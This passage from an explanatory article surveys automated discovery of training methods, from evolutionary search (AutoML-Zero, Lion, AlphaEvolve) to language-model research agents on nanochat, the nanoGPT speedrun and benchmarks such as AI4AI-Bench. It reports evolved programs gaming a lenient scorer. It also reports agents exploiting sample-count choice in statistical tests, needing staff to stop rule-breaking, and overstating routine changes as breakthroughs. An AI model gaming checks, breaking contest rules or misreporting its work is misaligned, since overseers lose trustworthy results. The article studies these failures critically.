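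The search again uses ageing evolution, this time starting from empty programs. Mutations add or remove an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments, or replace a whole part of the program with random instructions. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system skipped programs that behaved identically to ones it had already tested.

Real and colleagues used random search to measure how rare working programs are. They fixed the program's length and allowed only the necessary operations, but even for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ did as well as the standard method. For harder tasks, the proportion fell to as little as one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

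To test whether evolution could find a neural network, the researchers generated data with small random networks that had eight inputs. When they scored programs on a single data set, the evolved program stored the weights of the network that had generated it as constants. No fixed set of weights could fit many data sets, such as 100, and when programs were scored on that many, evolution produced a two-layer network and working code for backpropagation, the standard way of computing its gradients. The permitted operations were those that such a network needs, so this was a rediscovery under favourable conditions.

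The main experiment used the full list of operations on more realistic data. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as cats and trucks, after compressing the image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat an ordinary two-layer network on pairs of classes it had not seen. Real and colleagues tested the best program on full-size images after tuning its constants, and gave the baselines as much computation as the evolved program had received in total:

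| Method | Accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.65% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied input values together, rescaled gradients to a fixed length and accumulated weights during training. All four resemble techniques that researchers already used. Evolution also adapted programs to their conditions. In an experiment where the population started from a working neural network, a falling learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when training had to be short, and in 3 of 30 when there was more time.

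Human choices still limited what the search could find. The system processed one example at a time, so it could not discover methods that compare examples within a batch. It had no loops, so evolution would have to find each layer of a deep network separately. It also could not express convolutions, which the best image classifiers of the time used. Beating a two-layer network was therefore far from improving on the best methods of 2020. However, the experiment showed that evolution can assemble a complete learning algorithm from parts that do not contain one.

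### Lion: an evolved optimiser that people simplified

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search to one function, the optimiser, and started from AdamW instead of an empty program. The function received the weights, their gradients and the learning rate, and could store two quantities per weight, as AdamW does. Its statements could use 45 mathematical functions. Even in this smaller space, the best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

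Chen and colleagues used ageing evolution with a population of 1,000. Each candidate program trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 89% duplicated the computation of an earlier program, so the system had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. The project took about 3,000 TPU-days. As a control, they let evolution change only AdamW's constants and gave it four times the computation. Searching over programs gave clearly better scores, so on these small tasks the gain came from more than hyperparameter tuning.

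The small tasks also created the main risk, which Chen and colleagues call meta-overfitting. In many searches, scores on these tasks kept rising while the same programs got worse at training larger models. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times as large, and tested only those that beat the baseline on one 100 times as large.

The program that came through this selection was needlessly complicated. Software had already deleted statements with no effect on the output, and people did the rest:

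| What the evolved program did | How Chen and colleagues simplified it |
|---|---|
| Limited the gradient's size and took its arcsine | Removed both steps, with no loss of quality |
| Divided a number by the square root of its square | Replaced this with the number's sign |
| Updated its memory with two weighted averages, using the constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Used one average with the constant 0.99 |
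| Computed a hyperbolic cosine | Deleted it, because the next step overwrites the result |

The third change was approximate. The two original constants multiply to 0.997, but rounding them to 0.9 and 1.1 makes the product 0.99. Old gradients therefore decay about three times as fast in the published version of Lion as in the program found by evolutionary search.

With weights w, gradient g, learning rate η, weight decay δ and stored momentum m, Lion's update is

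u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + δw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate, η, whether the gradient is large or tiny. These steps are usually larger than AdamW's, so Lion needs a lower learning rate and a higher weight decay. It stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two. In one case, this memory saving halved the number of chips needed to train an image model.

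Chen and colleagues found that Lion raised one image transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 75.48% to 77.44%, but ResNet-50's only from 76.34% to 76.45%. On their largest language-modelling data set, it gave the same perplexity as Adafactor, another standard optimiser, throughout training. Wen and colleagues' comparison of equally tuned optimisers, which included Lion, found smaller gains over AdamW than many papers had claimed. Google nevertheless uses Lion to train a model that predicts ad clicks. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that Lion's abrupt switch between plus and minus can keep some models from converging, and describes a later version that replaces the sign with a smooth curve.

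Optimisers that use the sign of the gradient existed long before Lion, but Lion introduced a new way of combining two averages, one to compute each step and another to keep as a memory of past gradients. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam. That search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, so the result may partly reflect what works early in training.

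### The trade-off between narrow and wide spaces

These experiments differ greatly in how much people fixed in advance and in how often a random candidate works.

| Search | What people fixed | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the DARTS space | Operations, arrangement of cells, training recipe | All 214 scored between 96.18% and 97.56% |
| Lion | Everything except the optimiser, which started as AdamW | None of 2 million came close to AdamW |
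| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations and the order of learning and testing | About one in 10⁷ worked for linear regression |

A search is likely to succeed in a narrow space because the people who designed the space have already removed most of the bad options. But this also leaves mostly designs they could have foreseen, so even a perfect search may gain little. A wide space could contain something new, but nearly all of its programs are useless, so the search uses its compute rediscovering what people already know. Real and colleagues add that designing a good narrow space takes expert time, which automated search was supposed to save.

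The search space stayed wide, but starting from AdamW meant that the search explored programs close to one that already worked, and the result was a variation on known optimisers. Small random edits are a poor way to go much further, because most break the program or change nothing. A useful change may also need several new statements at once, none of which helps by itself.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model as the mutation step

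A language model can make larger edits and still produce working code, because it has learned from a lot of existing code. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used one to evolve single functions of 10 to 20 lines. It found a new result on the problem of finding large sets of points with no three in a line, but *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

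Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to whole files of hundreds of lines. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats this loop:

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other good or unusual programs for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user.
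3. Ask a language model for specific replacements in the parent's code.
4. Apply the changes and run the scoring function, starting with quick tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The database keeps several different kinds of good program, partly in separate populations, to avoid premature convergence. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch had needed millions, so it could use about 100 hours of computation to test each one. It used two versions of Gemini 2.0, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Since stronger language models gave better results in tests, the same loop should do better with current models.

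One AlphaEvolve experiment improved a learning algorithm directly. Novikov and colleagues started with a simple program that used gradient descent to look for ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. In 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, added noise to the gradients and changed the loss to favour whole and half numbers. Most of these ideas were familiar, but together they helped find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. The changes also raised the number of hyperparameters to tune from two to 13.

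The best-known effect on AI training was a faster kernel, a low-level routine used to train Gemini. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention by as much as 32.5%, and reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but they do not change how a model learns, since the faster kernel computes the same product as before.

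A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. The announcement does not say how well Klarna had optimised the model beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain an engineer could have achieved with ordinary tuning. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, updated later).

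Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with equal budgets. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applies the idea to training data. A language model writes a program that generates pretraining text, then rewrites the program based on how well a model trained on that text performs. The search keeps a rewrite only if it does at least as well as the best program so far.

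A language model eases the trade-off between narrow and wide search spaces but does not remove it. The search can in principle reach any program, but the model's proposals mostly resemble code that people have written. That is why so many of them work, and it probably also makes very unfamiliar ideas less likely.

### Why the search needs an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve relies entirely on its automated scorer to tell good ideas from plausible mistakes. Language models often propose code that looks right but fails, and no person could check thousands of candidates by hand. The scores determine which programs are rejected and which shape later prompts. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a scorer excludes tasks that need manual experiments. They concentrated on mathematics and computing, where a program can usually measure success.

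Scoring a candidate learning algorithm requires training a model with it. In practice, the model is small and trained only briefly, so meta-overfitting is a risk no matter how the candidates are generated.

A scorer can also reward the wrong thing. One task in Oved and colleagues' experiments was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored five times as high as the best independently written ones, because it scheduled only three transactions and the scorer accepted the result. Counting only programs that scheduled all 300 reduced the advantage to 2%. Three of the five scorers in the experiments accepted programs that skipped most of the task. Selection makes such errors worse because the search copies whatever scores highest. In one run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick.

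Writing a scorer that avoids these problems takes skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Often they could see what they had left out of the specification only after getting the first results.

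## Letting language-model agents edit the training code

The language model in AlphaEvolve only writes the edits, whereas a research agent also runs most of the search. The agent reads the training code, chooses an experiment, changes the code, starts the run and interprets the result.

### The autoresearch loop

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads `train.py` and the record of earlier experiments, and picks a change to try.
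2. It edits the file and saves the new version in git, a system that stores every version of a program.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. If the validation loss beats the best so far, it keeps the change. Otherwise it returns to the previous version.
5. It starts again, and continues until someone stops it.

Schmid (2026) points out in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent reads the git history when planning its next experiment, so the history also serves as its memory. Viewed as an evolutionary search, the method has a population of one, and the language model makes the mutations. Kept edits accumulate quickly, but the agent never goes back to a slightly worse program that might have led to a better one.

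The rule for keeping changes also lets luck in. Suppose that no edit had any effect and the scores differed only by seed noise. Experiment number n would then beat the baseline and all earlier experiments with probability 1/(n + 1), so 700 experiments would produce on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

false improvements. For 83 experiments the figure is about four. That is the number of experiments in a progress chart that Karpathy published, with 15 kept changes. Most were to numbers such as batch size and learning rates, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. One of the 15 replaced the random seed 42 with 137, which can't be an improvement in the method.

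### Karpathy's runs on nanochat

In March 2026, Karpathy applied a private version of autoresearch to nanochat, the testbed's parent project. Contributors to nanochat compete to train a model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. The model must beat the score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which is 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%.

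nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which Karpathy maintains, gives the result. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and its changes carried over to one with 24, where they cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The table sets this beside the earlier entries, which *nanochat* lists, and a second round of autoresearch.

| Change | Source of the change | Hours before | Hours after | Reduction |
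|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with 8-bit numbers | People | 3.04 | 2.91 | 4% |
| Doubling the batch size | People | 2.91 | 2.76 | 5% |
| New training data | People | 2.76 | 2.02 | 27% |
| About 20 changes | Agent, first round | 2.02 | 1.80 | 11% |
| Tuning and new architectural parts | Agent, second round | 1.80 | 1.65 | 8% |

The agent's first round achieved more than either of the first two human changes, but much less than the third. An agent could not have made the third change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data preparation is in the file that stays fixed.

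Karpathy repeated the full training run before and after the first round, so the evidence for the combined changes is good. Before the round, seven runs averaged 0.2571 on CORE, and three fell below the GPT-2 threshold. Afterwards, five runs averaged 0.2690, even though he had cut the training data per parameter by 8%. If the spread between runs stayed the same, the difference is almost four standard errors. Judging by CORE, he could have shortened training further, but he didn't because validation loss had barely improved, from 0.71854 to 0.71808 BPB. The repeated runs test the 20 changes together, so they don't show how many helped individually.

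Several of the agent's changes corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. According to Schmid, the code lacked a multiplier after QK-norm, so attention was spread too evenly over the text. It also lacked regularisation on the value embeddings, tables that feed information about each token directly into the attention layers. The agent also changed the attention window, AdamW's averaging constants, the weight decay schedule and the initialisation.

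For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code of a public contest in training a small GPT quickly. The agent produced more tuning and two architectural additions that helped, called smear and backout. Smear mixes a little of the previous token's embedding into the current one, and backout subtracts part of an earlier layer's output before the model makes its prediction. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* shows that both were already in the human contest.

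Kahn reports that critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the established field of automated machine learning. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has internet access. His description fits the second round, which included new code, better than the first, which was mostly tuning. But the new code adapted ideas people had already tested.

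Later systems did better on the same task. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the company Recursive, describes an automated research system that runs many lines of experiments in parallel and keeps what works. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the system scored 0.9109 BPB on the five-minute autoresearch task, compared with 0.9372 for the best program from dozens of people and their agents. The system's additions included lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, which feed into the attention layers. TPE had reached 0.9768 in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. Hardware differences make the comparison rough, but no setting of their 14 hyperparameters would have created those tables.

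### Nine targets instead of one

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, turned the autoresearch testbed into a broader comparison of research agents. Instead of asking for the lowest validation loss, they set a minimum quality and asked for the cheapest program that meets it. For a program p, the task is to

minimise Target(p), subject to BPB(p) < 1.05 and Resources(p) ≤ b

The target is one of nine quantities, such as the number of parameters or the training tokens needed to reach the required quality. The limits b stop a search from improving one quantity by using far more of another. They usually equal the amounts the unmodified program uses.

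Each search could run 100 experiments, including one on the unmodified program. A crashed experiment counted toward the 100 if the GPU had started work. Each experiment trained a model for up to ten minutes on one A100 GPU, always with the same seed. The table shows results with Claude Opus 5 as the language model, and the last column gives TPE's result divided by the best agent's.

| Target (lower is better) | Unmodified program | TPE | Sequential Search | Best agent | TPE ÷ best agent |
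|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per token (million operations) | 239 | 100 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 1.9 |
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 | 2.4 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 | 2.5 |
| Updates | 761 | 753 | 295 | 267 | 2.8 |
| Time to generate 512 tokens (ms) | 465 | 231 | 98.6 | 49.7 | 4.6 |
| The same after a long prompt (ms) | 642 | 295 | 61.3 | 29.5 | 10 |
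| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 16 |
| Memory per user request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 | 17,790 |

Sequential Search, a simple baseline that Chen and colleagues wrote, works much like autoresearch. One agent session proposes a change, a second implements it, and a third reviews the result. Each round begins with new sessions that read the written history, including failures. The search adopts a program if it meets the limits and improves the target. Between these improvements, it may also make up to four attempts to lower BPB without changing the target, so that later edits can give up more quality to improve the target.

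Programs found this way can score very close to the limit. In a shorter parameter search, Sequential Search ended with a model that scored 1.0497 BPB, just under the limit of 1.05. With only one seed, we can't know whether that model would still meet the limit after retraining. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit to 2.0, the same procedure shrank the model from 18.9 million parameters to 0.7 million, with a BPB of 1.996.

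A model that stores 1 KiB, the smallest figure in the table, must discard most of its context, because the vocabulary has 8,192 tokens and recording which 2,048 of them a request contains takes about 3 KiB. The model can still meet the quality limit, since nearby text is enough to predict many tokens, but someone who wanted a model for long documents would have to set a different limit.

### Why TPE came last

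TPE matched a code-editing agent in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, but here it was far behind every agent. The last column of the table suggests why. TPE did comparatively well on parameters and computation, which depth and width control directly, and worst on memory and generation speed, which a programmer would normally improve by rewriting the code.

The agents made such rewrites. In related searches with other quality limits, they let several layers share the stored results that attention looks back at, and had the optimiser keep one average per row of an embedding table instead of one per weight. To save parameters, an agent replaced eight separate layers with one layer that runs eight times. In pass ℓ the model computes

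u ← h + α_ℓ Attention(h)

h ← u + β_ℓ MLP(u)

where h is the model's internal state and MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Both parts use the same weights in every pass. The model learns only the scaling factors α_ℓ and β_ℓ separately for each pass. Setting DEPTH to 1 would also store a single layer, but the model would run it only once.

The resource limits also restricted what TPE could do. For the token target, the unmodified program already used all the computation per token, parameters and memory that the rules allowed, so TPE could not make the model larger to learn more from each token. It saved 11 million tokens, which is negligible because the unmodified program processes about 20 million between the evaluator's quality measurements.

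Other differences between the two studies also favoured the agents here. Claude Opus 5 is stronger than Opus 4.6, the best model that Ferreira and colleagues used, and TPE had 100 trials instead of about 317. The Arena has no agent limited to changing the preset numbers, so we can't separate the effect of a stronger model from that of a wider search space. The results also aren't evidence that TPE chooses values poorly, since CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation would have been restricted to the same list of hyperparameters.

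### Evolving populations of research

Research agents can also run evolutionary searches. GEAR, one of the systems in the Arena, evolves a population of research states instead of the configurations that a genetic algorithm would evolve. The table compares GEAR with the other agent systems. Chen and colleagues calculated Elo ratings separately for each language model, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

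| System | How it organises the search | Elo, Opus 5 | Elo, GPT-6 Astra | Experiments used (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | Teams of agents | 1729 | 1299 | 85 and 30 |
| Sequential Search | One program, one change at a time | 1688 | 1702 | 88 and 100 |
| Arbor | A tree of hypotheses | 1632 | 1460 | 54 and 15 |
| GEAR | An evolving population | 1622 | 1835 | 100 and 100 |
| Beam Search | Up to four programs, two changes to each | 1439 | 1423 | 97 and 96 |
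| Heuresis | An archive that preserves variety | 1350 | 1281 | 100 and 87 |

With GPT-6 Astra, GEAR beat Sequential Search on seven of the nine targets, but with Opus 5 it lost on six. Each result comes from one search, so some of this reversal may be luck. A few systems also stopped long before using their full budget. AutoScientists ranked first with Opus 5 and fifth of six with Astra, but it ran only 30 experiments per search with Astra.

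Like other population methods, Beam Search uses several experiments for each step. It tests eight candidates per generation, so 99 experiments allow 12 generations, and its final program can contain at most 12 successive edits, whereas Sequential Search can build on every experiment. A population should help more when many machines are free or when a single line of work gets stuck.

Systems that reach the same final score can need very different numbers of experiments to get there. On the training-time target with Opus 5, GEAR, Arbor, Beam Search and Heuresis all reached 270 seconds, but GEAR needed 12 experiments, Arbor 39, Beam Search 50 and Heuresis 99. These figures do not include what each system spent on its language model.

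### Training the winners for an hour

An agent that sees only ten-minute runs may find changes that don't help in longer ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues took six programs from the Arena and trained each from scratch for 60 minutes. "Saving" is how much less of the target resource each program had used after 30 minutes than the unmodified program needed to reach the same BPB.

| Program | Target of its search | Saving at 30 minutes | Ahead until | BPB at 60 minutes |
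|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | | | | 0.9295 |
| GEAR | Tokens | 43.3% | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Sequential Search | Tokens | 34.4% | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| AutoScientists | Time | 34.5% | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Sequential Search | Time | 28.5% | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| AutoScientists | Updates | 30.1% | not given | 0.9409 |
| Sequential Search | Updates | 39.6% | not given | 0.9365 |

The agents had found all six programs in 10-minute runs. All six were still ahead at 30 minutes but behind at 60. The main cause appears to be the learning-rate schedule. GEAR's token program had lowered its learning rate to 2% of the peak by minute 27, and the AutoScientists time program had lowered its rate to zero by minute 24. The AutoScientists program scored 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes because it had stopped learning. Someone planning an hour of training would stretch the schedule, and the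 test does not show how the programs would then compare.

A separate experiment dealt with this by searching with one-hour runs. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from all nine targets in a library and gave it to an agent that tried to lower BPB. None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the unmodified program, but all 25 in the sixth round did, and the best reached 0.9112 with the same number of parameters. Chen and colleagues did not compare this with an equally long search without the library, so it is unclear how much the borrowed ideas contributed. They highlight the last step, which splits part of each layer into two independent halves, but it lowered BPB only from 0.911221 to 0.911213. Ordinary tuning just before it had lowered BPB by over a hundred times as much.

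### Ten thousand runs on the speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed, offers a different test because people are competing in it at the same time. In one track, the model has 124 million parameters, and entrants may change only the optimiser, schedules, initialisation and related hyperparameters. They aim to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible.

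Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. The best human result was 2,990 steps.

| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First session, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| After the agents exchanged notes | not given | 3,205 |
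| Only ideas that passed a novelty check | No improvement on the baseline | No improvement on the baseline |
| First continuation | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Second continuation | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Both agents beat the human result, but they relied on human work to do so. Claude Code's final program used Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimiser that a contestant had published. The agent found it only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it, after which it downloaded the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a session. When the rules required original ideas, the agents produced many, but none improved on the baseline. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, likewise describes agents' contributions to four records in the wider speedrun as relatively shallow.

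The sessions were not fully autonomous either, since Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. Most interventions only checked on progress, but others stopped an agent from breaking the rules, moved it off a method it was overusing, or restarted it. Early on, staff had to make clear that the agents should keep improving after each new record, and this correction mattered a great deal.

Claude Code repeatedly said it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours of the first session. Codex kept working but could spend hours tuning the same few numbers, and it sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had come down, when a run that started slowly might still have caught up. The agents also tested new optimisers without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good ones. The same unequal tuning misled human researchers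 comparing optimisers with AdamW.

The agents rarely removed anything. Only about 5% of the runs tested whether a program would do as well without one of its parts. One thorough round of such tests, with some retuning, improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps, because some of the additions were harmful.

### The eight-run rule

In August 2026, Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment on the same track with tighter rules. In earlier runs, agents had exploited being able to choose how many samples went into the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent now had to train its program exactly eight times, on seeds it could not change. A fixed program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, rather than 3.28.

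The margin of 0.00141 allows for luck. Suppose a program's true average loss is exactly 3.28 and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The average of eight runs has a standard error of σ/√8, so the probability of passing by chance is

Φ(−0.00141 × √8 / σ)

Prime Intellect puts this probability at about one in a thousand, which implies that σ is about 0.0013. The rule therefore makes a false record unlikely on any one submission, but the risk grows over a long search. If the tests were independent, an agent that submitted 50 such programs would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one accepted.

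Eight runs per idea would use up the computing budget quickly, so agents needed a faster way to screen ideas. Many noticed that the loss varies little between runs with the same seed, so they could compare two programs on a shared seed. If the seed accounts for a share ρ of the variance in both programs' scores, sharing it reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs from σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.75, the standard deviation halves, the same reduction as averaging four independent runs of each program.

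### Eighteen models without the internet

The August experiment covered 18 language models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs. None had access to the internet, so they could not copy new submissions. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. For an agent that reached s steps, the share of the gap closed is

(3,290 − s) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps and so closed 564/690, or 81.7%. The table shows six of the models.

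| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The final results exaggerate Fable's lead over Opus 5, because Fable ran three times as long. After 24 hours Fable was 35 steps ahead, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs of most models and continued only the most promising one. The gap between the top two and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

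In another respect, the comparison disadvantages the agents, because they had to meet a stricter rule than the human record did. The starting program passed the contest's own test at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 under the eight-run rule. If the stricter rule also added 40 steps to the human record, Fable would have closed about 87% of the gap.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable's improvements resembled published ones, such as better scaling of the updates, limits on the size of weights and averaging the weights near the end of training. It had to rediscover or recall these without seeing the contest's latest entries. Comparing two GPT-5.5 results gives a rough idea of how much seeing such entries helps. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May with internet access, human intervention and about two weeks, and 3,234 steps in August, working alone with one day.

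### What separated strong agents from weak ones

Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, so their results differed mainly because of how they tested those ideas. Weaker agents dropped a whole family of methods after a bad result from one random seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalisation because of its own scaling bugs. Weaker agents also discarded changes whose gains were too small to set a record alone, although several together might have.

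Stronger agents used their training runs more selectively, trying borderline ideas on three seeds and moving to eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Prime Intellect had deliberately given the agents no hint about the small variation within a seed, and the figure it gave them for the overall noise was slightly too high. Agents measured the noise for themselves in about 62 of 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

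The best agents also recognised that a negative result might no longer hold after the program changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to one of the optimiser's averaging constants after other parts of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had contributed to its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable began to test pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. A loop that keeps only individual improvements would have rejected both changes in such a pair.

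Some agents ran small simulations before using the GPUs, with mixed success. Muon applies a polynomial several times to each update matrix to bring its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, close to 1. Kimi K3 used differential evolution to find better coefficients for the polynomial. In the simulation, this narrowed the range of singular values from 0.68–1.13 to 0.9991–1.0009. In training, the loss was slightly higher with the new coefficients, at 3.28895 compared with 3.28684. Two runs are too few to establish that the new coefficients are worse, but bringing the singular values much closer to 1 produced no visible gain.

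## Testing whether agents invent methods or only tune them

An agent that edits training code can change how a model learns, or it can use its whole budget adjusting hyperparameters. The final loss does not show which it did, so in 2026 several groups tested research agents by examining what the agents changed as well as how much the results improved.

### Where tuning ends

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hyperparameter changes from algorithmic changes by what they alter, not by their size. A hyperparameter is a number that the training algorithm takes as given, whereas an algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself, for example the loss it minimises or the update it applies to the weights.

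Take a classifier that assigns probability p to the correct answer. The usual loss is −log p. An easy example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and a hard one with p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, about 22 times as much. Doubling the learning rate doubles the step for both examples and leaves their relative influence alone. Now replace the loss with

−(1 − p)² log p

The loss on the easy example falls to 0.001, while the loss on the hard example falls only to 1.87, so the ratio of the hard loss to the easy loss rises to about 1,770. Training now concentrates on the examples the model gets wrong, which changing the learning rate could not have achieved.

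Whether a change counts as tuning, however, depends on the program the agent started from. Once somebody has written the code for the new loss, the exponent 2 is a hyperparameter, and setting it to 0 gives back the original loss. A search program could then switch between the two losses by changing that number.

Learning-rate schedules are a borderline case. A cosine schedule sets the learning rate at step t of T to

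η(t) = ½η₀(1 + cos(πt/T))

which falls smoothly from η₀ to zero. One can regard this as T numbers that the update rule takes as given, which makes it tuning, or as a new rule in place of a constant, which makes it algorithmic. Chi and colleagues are not consistent here. Their introduction lists schedules beside objectives and update rules, but when they later classify changes, they count the learning rate as a hyperparameter and have no category for schedules. A schedule that lowers the rate whenever the loss stops improving has a better claim to be algorithmic, because training then responds to something it previously ignored.

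An algorithmic change is not necessarily new, either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly treated cosine schedules as a creative breakthrough, although they have been standard practice for years. An agent's own description of its work is therefore poor evidence that it invented something.

### Ten repositories and a hidden evaluator

In AI4AI-Bench, an agent gets one of ten published research repositories and must improve the training algorithm inside. The tasks range from fine-tuning a small model on programming problems to removing 70% of a language model's weights with as little damage as possible. The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU, during which it can run experiments and check an approximate score that takes little compute as often as it likes. Only its source code is kept. A fresh machine then runs that code from the start for up to 12 hours,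 and an evaluator that the agent could not consult scores the result. The repository's original code gets the same time limit, so an agent can't win just by training for longer.

Because the ten tasks use different measures, Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model with no information about the task scores 0, the algorithm that the repository ships scores 0.1, and the best conceivable result scores 1. For a result x better than the shipped algorithm's result b, with optimum x*, the score is

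0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b)/(x* − b)

Scores for language models are based on the logarithm of perplexity. The supplied pruning method leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4 (logarithm 3.98), and the optimum is 1 (logarithm 0). A submission that reaches 16.2 (logarithm 2.79) has covered 30% of the distance on the logarithmic scale and scores 0.37.

Chi and colleagues tested six language models at various levels of reasoning effort, 29 configurations in all, and gave each configuration one attempt at every task. The mean score was 0.166, meaning the average submission covered about 7% of the distance from the shipped algorithm to the optimum. Claude Opus 5, the best model, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent left the repository worse than it found it or returned nothing usable.

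The scale makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because several of the optima it uses are out of reach. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a model to predict every token of the test text with certainty. A score of 0.4 on the pruning task may be close to the practical limit, so the comparison with 0.1 is more informative than the distance from 1.

### What the submissions changed

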